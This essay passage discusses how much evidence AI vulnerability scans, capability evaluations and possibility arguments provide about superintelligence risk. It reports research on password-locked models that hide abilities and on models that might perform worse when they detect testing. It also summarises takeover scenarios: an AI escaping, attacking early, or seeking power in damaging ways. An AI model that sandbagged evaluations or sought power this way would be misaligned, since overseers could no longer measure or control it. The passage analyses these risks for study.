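How much evidence five million tests provide depends on each test's chance of exposing the flaw. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance, all of them would miss it with a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. The real chance per test was probably much lower, because running a line of code doesn't test it under every condition in which it could go wrong. Five million cars can cross a bridge safely without showing that it would hold a heavy lorry. Repeated searches provide much more evidence when they differ. If p starts at 50 per cent and five independent searches fail, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, p falls to about 14 per cent. If the five searches all miss the same things, it falls only to about 41 per cent.

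People who said the code was sound because experts had examined it for decades were therefore overestimating r, at least for some kinds of flaw. The experts' work may still have been useful, since a list of the flaws they missed leaves out the ones they caught, and OpenBSD may still have had far fewer flaws than most systems.

The results were less dramatic for curl, a data-transfer program whose library runs in an estimated thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that a scan with Mythos had found just one security flaw. He concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing, but the result could also have meant that curl had hardly any flaws left.

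They would have been wrong, because in November Anthropic's scanning service, which may use a different model, reported 45 more security flaws in curl, some of them real. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* explains that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. By then the maintainers had confirmed 81 security flaws in 2026, though some of these came before the Mythos scan.

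If all five flaws confirmed in November already existed in May, the Mythos scan found at most one of six, which would put r at about 17 per cent for flaws like these. This estimate is very rough, because curl's code changes every day and some of the flaws may have been new. The scan may also have been better at finding serious flaws than trivial ones.

For these reasons, a clean AI audit today is good evidence only if we know how reliably the audit finds flaws. One way to estimate this is to plant known flaws in a copy of the code and count how many the AI finds. If it finds 18 out of 20, r is about 90 per cent for flaws of that kind. Even then, if the original code has 20 flaws and the AI has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each, it will find all of them only 12 per cent of the time.

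A clean result is stronger evidence when many different searchers have tried. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, people have recently sent curl hundreds of reports, all prepared with some AI help, and the November scan produced nothing that the maintainers rated above low. That is fairly good evidence that serious flaws in curl are now rare. This evidence will weaken when a better model appears or developers change the code.

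### Abilities that tests don't reveal

Researchers test whether an AI model has a dangerous ability by looking for a prompt, a set of tools or some extra training with which the model succeeds. Finding one shows that the model has the ability, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model lacks it, because they may not have searched well enough.

In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a set of arithmetic word problems, and it answered 17.7 per cent of them correctly. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the same model got 78.7 per cent right. Anyone who had tested it only with the original prompt would have badly underestimated what it could do.

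Researchers can estimate r here by hiding an ability on purpose, much as a software developer can plant flaws. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They could often recover the hidden ability fully, without the password, by training the models further on a few good examples. Such training therefore has a much higher r than a handful of prompts. But the researchers had hidden these abilities in a known way, and this training may work less well on a model that has a reason to do badly and can tell when it is being tested.

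Failure to elicit an ability is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it, unless the researchers tried hard and have shown that their methods work on similar models. Testers who report a failure should say how many attempts they made, which tools they gave the model and whether they tried further training. Otherwise nobody can estimate r, and a model that failed on ten simple prompts will look as safe as one that failed after months of work by skilled testers.

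## Whether a bare possibility justifies concern

Testers who spend months looking for a dangerous ability in a model and find none still can't prove that it has none, so someone can always reply that it could have one. People make the same kind of claim about what a superintelligence could do, and then have to decide whether "it could happen" is a good enough reason to act.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson met this problem in debates about nanotechnology. Opponents said it could lead to devices that control people's minds, and enthusiasts said it could supply cheap solar energy, although nobody knew whether either was feasible. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument, meaning one that draws a practical conclusion only from the fact that something could happen. The negative version goes roughly like this:

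A can lead to B.

B would be bad.

So we should not do A.

In the positive version, B would be good, so we should do A.

Some of these arguments are reasonable. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should still put it down. He gains almost nothing by pulling the trigger, and nobody can think of a comparable way in which pulling it might save his life. Hansson contrasts this with an argument against research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ. The devices could prove toxic after years of use, but they could also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

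But people can make an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson thinks we should usually ignore a possibility that applies equally to all our options. He also warns against considering only the possibilities somebody happens to have mentioned, or picking the ones that support what we already believe.

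### Two tests

Hansson proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. For example, armies could use insect-sized flying robots to attack, but they could also use them to gather intelligence, which might prevent wars. In the test of alternative causes, we check whether something just as bad is equally plausible without the action. Nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could any other useful technology that people funded instead.

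We can apply both tests to the argument that people shouldn't build a superintelligence because it could cause human extinction, and to a hopeful argument of the same form.

| Argument | Alternative effect | Alternative cause |
|---|---|---|
| It could cause extinction, so don't build it | It could prevent extinction, for instance by stopping an engineered pandemic | People could die out without it, in such a pandemic |
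| It could cure Alzheimer's disease, so build it | It could help someone create a new disease | Human researchers could find a cure without it |

Both arguments fail if all anyone knows is that a superintelligence could cause extinction or could prevent it. Hansson requires only that we can't tell which possibility is more plausible, not that the opposite one is. But an equally important opposite possibility only cancels the original argument, so these two possibilities give us no more reason to build a superintelligence than not to.

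To rescue the argument against building a superintelligence, someone has to show that extinction is more plausible with one than without one. History helps a little, because it suggests that natural disasters such as asteroids and volcanoes pose a low risk. People have existed for about 3,000 centuries. If such disasters had a 1 per cent chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only a species that has survived can make the calculation. The extinctions that a superintelligence might prevent are therefore mostly ones that people might cause.

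The two sides are also less symmetrical because people who wait can still build a superintelligence later. Suppose the other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and a superintelligence would remove them all. Waiting ten years would then add about 1 percentage point to the risk. If ten years of safety research would lower the risk from the superintelligence by more than that, waiting makes extinction less likely. This argument is much better than the original, but it depends on estimates that people can dispute.

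People often try to avoid such estimates by putting the burden of proof on the other side. Haggstrom (2017) criticises two sceptics who treat superintelligence as a "mere logical possibility" until somebody demonstrates more. He points out that an enthusiast could reverse this by arguing that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some obstacle, such as that only a blind search through an astronomical number of programs could find a superintelligent one. Until somebody proves that such an obstacle exists, the enthusiast could treat the sceptics' view as the mere logical possibility. Haggstrom defends neither rule, and there seems to be little reason to accept one without the other.

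### Five steps and three marks of seriousness

In 2011 Hansson included the tests in a longer procedure with five steps:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may make some of them more specific and refute others.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Choose a course of action that would be defensible in retrospect.

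The second step can settle the matter by itself. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared its collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years. One objection was that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might stay. The physicists therefore looked at much denser stars, which would have stopped such black holes. The survival of those stars was evidence that the collider was safe, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

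For the fourth step, Hansson looks for three signs of seriousness: novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems in balance. CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, had all three. They were new chemicals, they spread through the whole atmosphere and lasted for decades, and they upset the balance between the processes that create and destroy ozone.

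Nothing like a superintelligence has existed before. It could copy itself around the world, it would affect economies and governments, and if it caused human extinction, the result would be permanent. These are good reasons to examine the possibility of extinction closely, but they don't make extinction more likely. They also apply to the hopeful possibility that a superintelligence permanently transforms medicine everywhere.

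The fifth step uses a method from Hansson's *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007). The people deciding imagine that one possible future has happened, look back at their decision, and judge it by the values they hold now. Suppose they refuse to build a superintelligence and hundreds of millions of people later die of diseases it might have cured. They could defend the refusal more easily if they had spent the time finding out whether a safe one was possible. If they build one and it kills everybody, nobody will be left to look back, but people can still imagine that future now and ask what they would wish they had checked.

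### When "if" becomes "then"

All of this assumes that people remember they are discussing a possibility. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, argues that they often forget. They begin a sentence with something that might happen and end it with something everyone must do about it now. They say, for example, that if molecular manufacturing becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for an age of global abundance, and this makes the abundance sound inevitable.

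Nordmann's clearest example is living for ever. He accepts that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But the argument easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent every death, each year of delay would mean about 60 million lives lost. But if there is only a 5 per cent chance that it could do this, the expected number of lives lost to delay is 3 million a year, before subtracting the people it might kill.

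A forecast can also seem more credible beside wilder ones. Nordmann quotes a newspaper article that predicted people would routinely use brain implants within 30 years, and called this anything but far-fetched because it was the most conservative of a range of scenarios. By that standard, a prediction that a superintelligence will cure every disease looks cautious beside a prediction that it will rebuild the galaxy.

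Nordmann accepts some claims that begin with "if". When people say that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues at its current rate, listeners ask whether it will continue and whether anyone can stop it. He wants people to ask similar questions about speculative technologies. Richard Jones reports in *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann wants scientists and engineers to distinguish publicly between what is physically possible and what is technically feasible.

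He also argues that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. Critics of the idea that AI could cause extinction make a similar point. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* calls it the Distraction Argument and names Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg among those who say that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with about 10,800 people, in which reading about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is some evidence against the argument, although governments and researchers still have limited budgets to divide between the two.

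In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientists would have to make progress without ethical guidance, and ethicists would have to give up some of their most important projects. In her view, people should concentrate on the problems where they can do the most good, which aren't always the most likely or most current ones. A very unlikely outcome may deserve preparation if it would be bad enough.

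Roache is right that low probability alone isn't a good reason to ignore something. But her reply doesn't resolve Nordmann's complaint about "if" and "then", because anyone who wants to do the most good has to keep track of how likely each possibility is.

### Many steps and many routes

People often estimate how likely a disaster is by multiplying the chances of its steps, as the first section did with the five premises. Six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, give

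0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

But if any of twenty independent routes could lead to disaster, each with only a 5 per cent chance, the total is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls the first kind of model conjunctive and the second disjunctive. Its example of a conjunctive model is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, given the ones before it.

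| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are capable enough and plan for themselves | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| They end up taking power from humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

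These multiply to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Some people distrust this method because it has failed badly. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of becoming the Republican nominee for president. *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75 per cent, and he won it.

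Silver's first estimate might have been reasonable given what people knew at the time. The mistake was probably in his estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has passed four stages is likely to be stronger than he first seemed, so his chance of passing the fifth should be higher. People also hesitate to say that anything is 95 per cent likely. If each of six steps really has a 95 per cent chance and a cautious forecaster puts each at 80, he will put the chance of passing all six at 26 per cent instead of 74.

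Multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps is correct if every step is necessary and each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned this way and recommends that nobody else does, which goes too far. A list can also be too short. A reader of his essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* estimated the chance that cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperatures after death, would let him live again. He multiplied the probabilities of four steps, 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, and got about 5 per cent. Another reader pointed out that he had left out the chance of dying in a way that kept his brain fit to preserve. A third reader had found that more than half of deaths in his own age group were too sudden or destructive for that. Adding this step would at least halve the estimate for someone in that age group.

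Supporters of the disjunctive approach answer that a list of steps describes only one scenario. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, accepts that any very specific scenario can be criticized for having too many details, so he lists alternatives at each point. An AI might escape, a company might release it to make money, or it might officially only give advice, but advice that nobody dares to ignore. It might have one dangerous ability, such as designing biological weapons, without being a superintelligence. It might also attack early, despite a poor chance of success, because it expects a rival AI to act first, and even a failed attack could kill millions of people.

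Choosing one option from each main part of Sotala's table, except the part on when the AI turns against people, gives 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 324 combinations. These routes are not independent, since nearly all of them need an AI that acts against people's interests and that people fail to stop in time. The table below compares independent routes with routes that share a premise. Each route has a 5 per cent chance of working in both columns. In the last column, all the routes need the same premise, which has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and if it is true, each route has an independent 25 per cent chance of working.

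| Number of routes | Chance of disaster if the routes are independent | Chance if they share the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| 20 | 64% | just under 20% |
| 100 | 99% | just under 20% |

The total chance of the scenarios can't exceed the chance of the requirement they share, which here is 20 per cent. The same limit applies to the tactics of Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. A sceptic therefore does better to challenge a shared premise than to refute scenarios one at a time, and someone who expects disaster needs to show that the shared premises are likely.

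*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that slightly overestimating each route in a long list can greatly inflate the combined probability. If each of twenty independent routes has a 1 per cent chance of working and someone puts it at 5 per cent, the estimated chance that at least one works is 64 per cent instead of 18. The essay adds that people rarely do this calculation and just say that the case is disjunctive, which makes the overestimate harder to notice.

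The same future can even look conjunctive or disjunctive depending on which outcome we list the steps for. *What are the odds?* (2025) sets out a model with four layers of protection, any of which would save humanity. They are a technical plateau (T), where AI never becomes powerful enough; a cultural plateau (C), where people stop developing it; alignment (A), where powerful AI doesn't try to destroy people; and oversight (O), where people can detect and stop an AI that does. The chance of doom is the chance that they all fail:

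P(doom) = P(¬T) × P(¬C | ¬T) × P(¬A | ¬T, ¬C) × P(¬O | ¬T, ¬C, ¬A).

Here ¬ means that the layer fails and the vertical bar means "given that". If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is about 6 per cent. If that chance is 90 per cent, the probability of doom is about 66 per cent.

Nate Soares argues instead that many things have to go right for people to survive. If survival needs six things, each with an 80 per cent chance, people have only a 26 per cent chance of surviving. The two sides disagree about whether one success is enough for survival. Oversight would be a full layer of protection if people could control a hostile AI indefinitely, but not if they could control it only until it became more capable.

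### Expected value and Pascal's mugger

Once people have a probability, they can multiply it by how much is at stake and choose the option with the highest total, or expected value. A 1 per cent chance of losing £1 million can therefore justify spending up to £10,000 to remove the risk. The rule works well for ordinary risks but gives strange results when the stakes are enormous and the probability is tiny.

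In Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. He promises to use magic powers to give Pascal a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that this is true, so the offer has an expected value of

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days.

The wallet is worth only about one happy day to him, so he hands it over. A smaller probability wouldn't have changed his decision, because the mugger could have promised more.

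Hansson's test of alternative effects suggests the reply that some other magician might reward Pascal for refusing. Yudkowsky's original version of the problem, *Pascal's Mugging*, explains that this reply fails for an agent that calculates everything exactly, because such an agent acts on any difference between the two possibilities, however small. If the reward for refusing is 99 per cent as likely as the reward for paying, the difference in probability is 10⁻¹⁸ and paying is still worth one happy day. If that isn't enough to persuade Pascal, the mugger can promise ten times as many days.

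In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugger who uses research on existential risk instead of magic. Suppose the future could contain 10¹⁶ people. If the mugger persuades someone that handing over a wallet has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving that future, the mugger can claim that doing so saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Anyone who defends work on superintelligence only by multiplying a tiny chance by a vast number of future lives is vulnerable to the same trick.

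Philosophers have found no solution without drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that the problem arises even for people who don't maximize expected value. Suppose someone holds a prize and can repeatedly swap it for one ten times larger, but each swap reduces the chance of getting anything by a tenth of its current value. Every swap looks attractive, yet after 100 of them the chance is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every such swap reckless, and call someone timid if at some point they would refuse a slightly less likely prize, however much larger it is.

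Not every case with high stakes is a Pascal's mugging, though. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry, says that people misapply the term to cases where the probability isn't small. They can also confuse a project's chance of success with one person's share of it. If 10,000 people work equally on a project with a 10 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, each adds only about a 1 in 100,000 chance, but the project is still well worth doing.

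Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a bare possibility justifies concern, though he is sometimes accused of relying on it. In *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, he recalls telling a man that people and chimpanzees share too much DNA for it to be a coincidence. He put the odds against coincidence at something like 2 to the power of 750 million to one, and the man answered, "But there's still a chance, right?" Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't have been that certain, but he thinks that someone who ignores an argument because it has a tiny chance of being wrong might as well ignore a proof.

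Yudkowsky is equally wary of people who invent small numbers. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". Asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's figure was too low, because nothing in the physics of the time counted against a chain reaction. He doesn't take the exchange as a lesson about multiplying small chances by large stakes. He suspects that Fermi would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer.

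Someone who wants action can invent a number just as easily. Yudkowsky also says that existing physics implies molecular nanotechnology ought to work, but the missing parts of the design leave room for doubt. He thinks disaster from superintelligence is very likely, so his case for worrying about it doesn't depend on a tiny probability. People who disagree should dispute his estimate instead of accusing him of Pascal's reasoning.

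### Precaution and security

The precautionary principle is meant to apply without exact probabilities. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. But the principle doesn't include a way to decide which threats to take seriously. If every conceivable threat counts, it forbids both building a superintelligence and giving up the protection that one might provide.

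Some supporters therefore apply it only to credible threats. Roache objects that this would ignore some risks that even cost-benefit analysis counts, because an outcome can be too unlikely to seem credible but still bad enough to matter. The restriction helps against Pascal's mugger but would be a mistake for large asteroids, which very rarely hit the Earth but are cheap to look for.

Security engineers use a stricter standard. They treat a system as insecure until they have good reason to rule out an attack, even if nobody has carried one out. In 2005 researchers showed that SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, was weaker than its designers intended. The next year, the American standards agency told government departments to stop using it for digital signatures by the end of 2010. Nobody published two different files that passed as the same until 2017.

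This standard makes sense because attackers look for weaknesses. Suppose a fence one kilometre long has a gap one metre wide. A sheep that wanders up to it at a random spot has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the gap, but a fox that walks along the whole fence will find it. A hostile superintelligence would be more like the fox, so the small chance that a random failure gets past a safeguard would be a poor guide to the danger. The security standard can't be used to determine whether a superintelligence would be hostile.

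Defenders also have to say what kind of attacker they are defending against. Engineers can show that a cipher resists every known attack by someone with a certain amount of computing power, but they can't show that a building resists every attack by someone with unlimited abilities. No one could meet a standard that required them to rule out every possible attack by a superintelligence.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

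How much evidence people need depends on what they are deciding. If a measure costs C and would prevent a fraction f of a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above

C / (f × L).

Suppose engineers suspect a crack in a dam above a town, and a collapse would cost £10 billion. A survey costs £1 million and might lead to repairs that prevent a tenth of the expected loss, so it is worth doing if the chance of collapse is above 0.1 per cent. Keeping the reservoir half empty until the owner proves the dam safe costs £200 million and prevents half the loss, so the threshold is 4 per cent. Draining it for good costs £3 billion and prevents all of the loss, so the threshold is 30 per cent. An engineer who thinks the chance is 1 per cent should support the survey and oppose the other two measures.

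Decisions about superintelligence differ in the same way, even though nobody can calculate the thresholds so neatly.

| Decision | Cost if the worry is unfounded | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission research | Money and researchers' time | A specific possibility that survives Hansson's two tests |
| Require a safety case | Delay, and the loss of some systems that were safe | A plausible way for the harm to happen, and signs that systems are approaching the abilities it needs |
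| Ban the technology | The loss of its benefits, and the cost of enforcement | Good reason to think that the danger outweighs the benefits and that milder measures would fail |

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. The requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the security standard does. But no AI company could rule out every strategy a superintelligence might think of, so requiring this would amount to a ban. Regulators would have to specify which dangers a company must rule out and how confident it must be.

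A ban needs the strongest evidence because it gives up the most. In Bostrom's simple model from the first section, people who care only about their own life expectancy should permanently refuse to launch a superintelligence only if the risk of extinction is above 97 per cent, or 33 per cent if the medical benefits are modest. Counting future generations could lower these thresholds a great deal, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. A temporary ban gives up much less than a permanent one, provided people can later lift it.

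Governments were able to restrict CFCs in stages. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how the gases could destroy ozone, but nobody had yet measured a loss. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when manufacturers already had cheap substitutes. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first limited CFC production and later ended most of it.

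People couldn't wait for direct evidence that a superintelligence causes extinction, so they would have to rely on what less capable systems do, on how well safeguards work against them, and on general arguments about what intelligence can achieve. Early research is valuable partly because it can supply evidence for or against a ban while there is still time to impose one. It would help if governments decided in advance which findings would be enough to justify a ban, because afterwards each side will be tempted to say the results support what it already believed.
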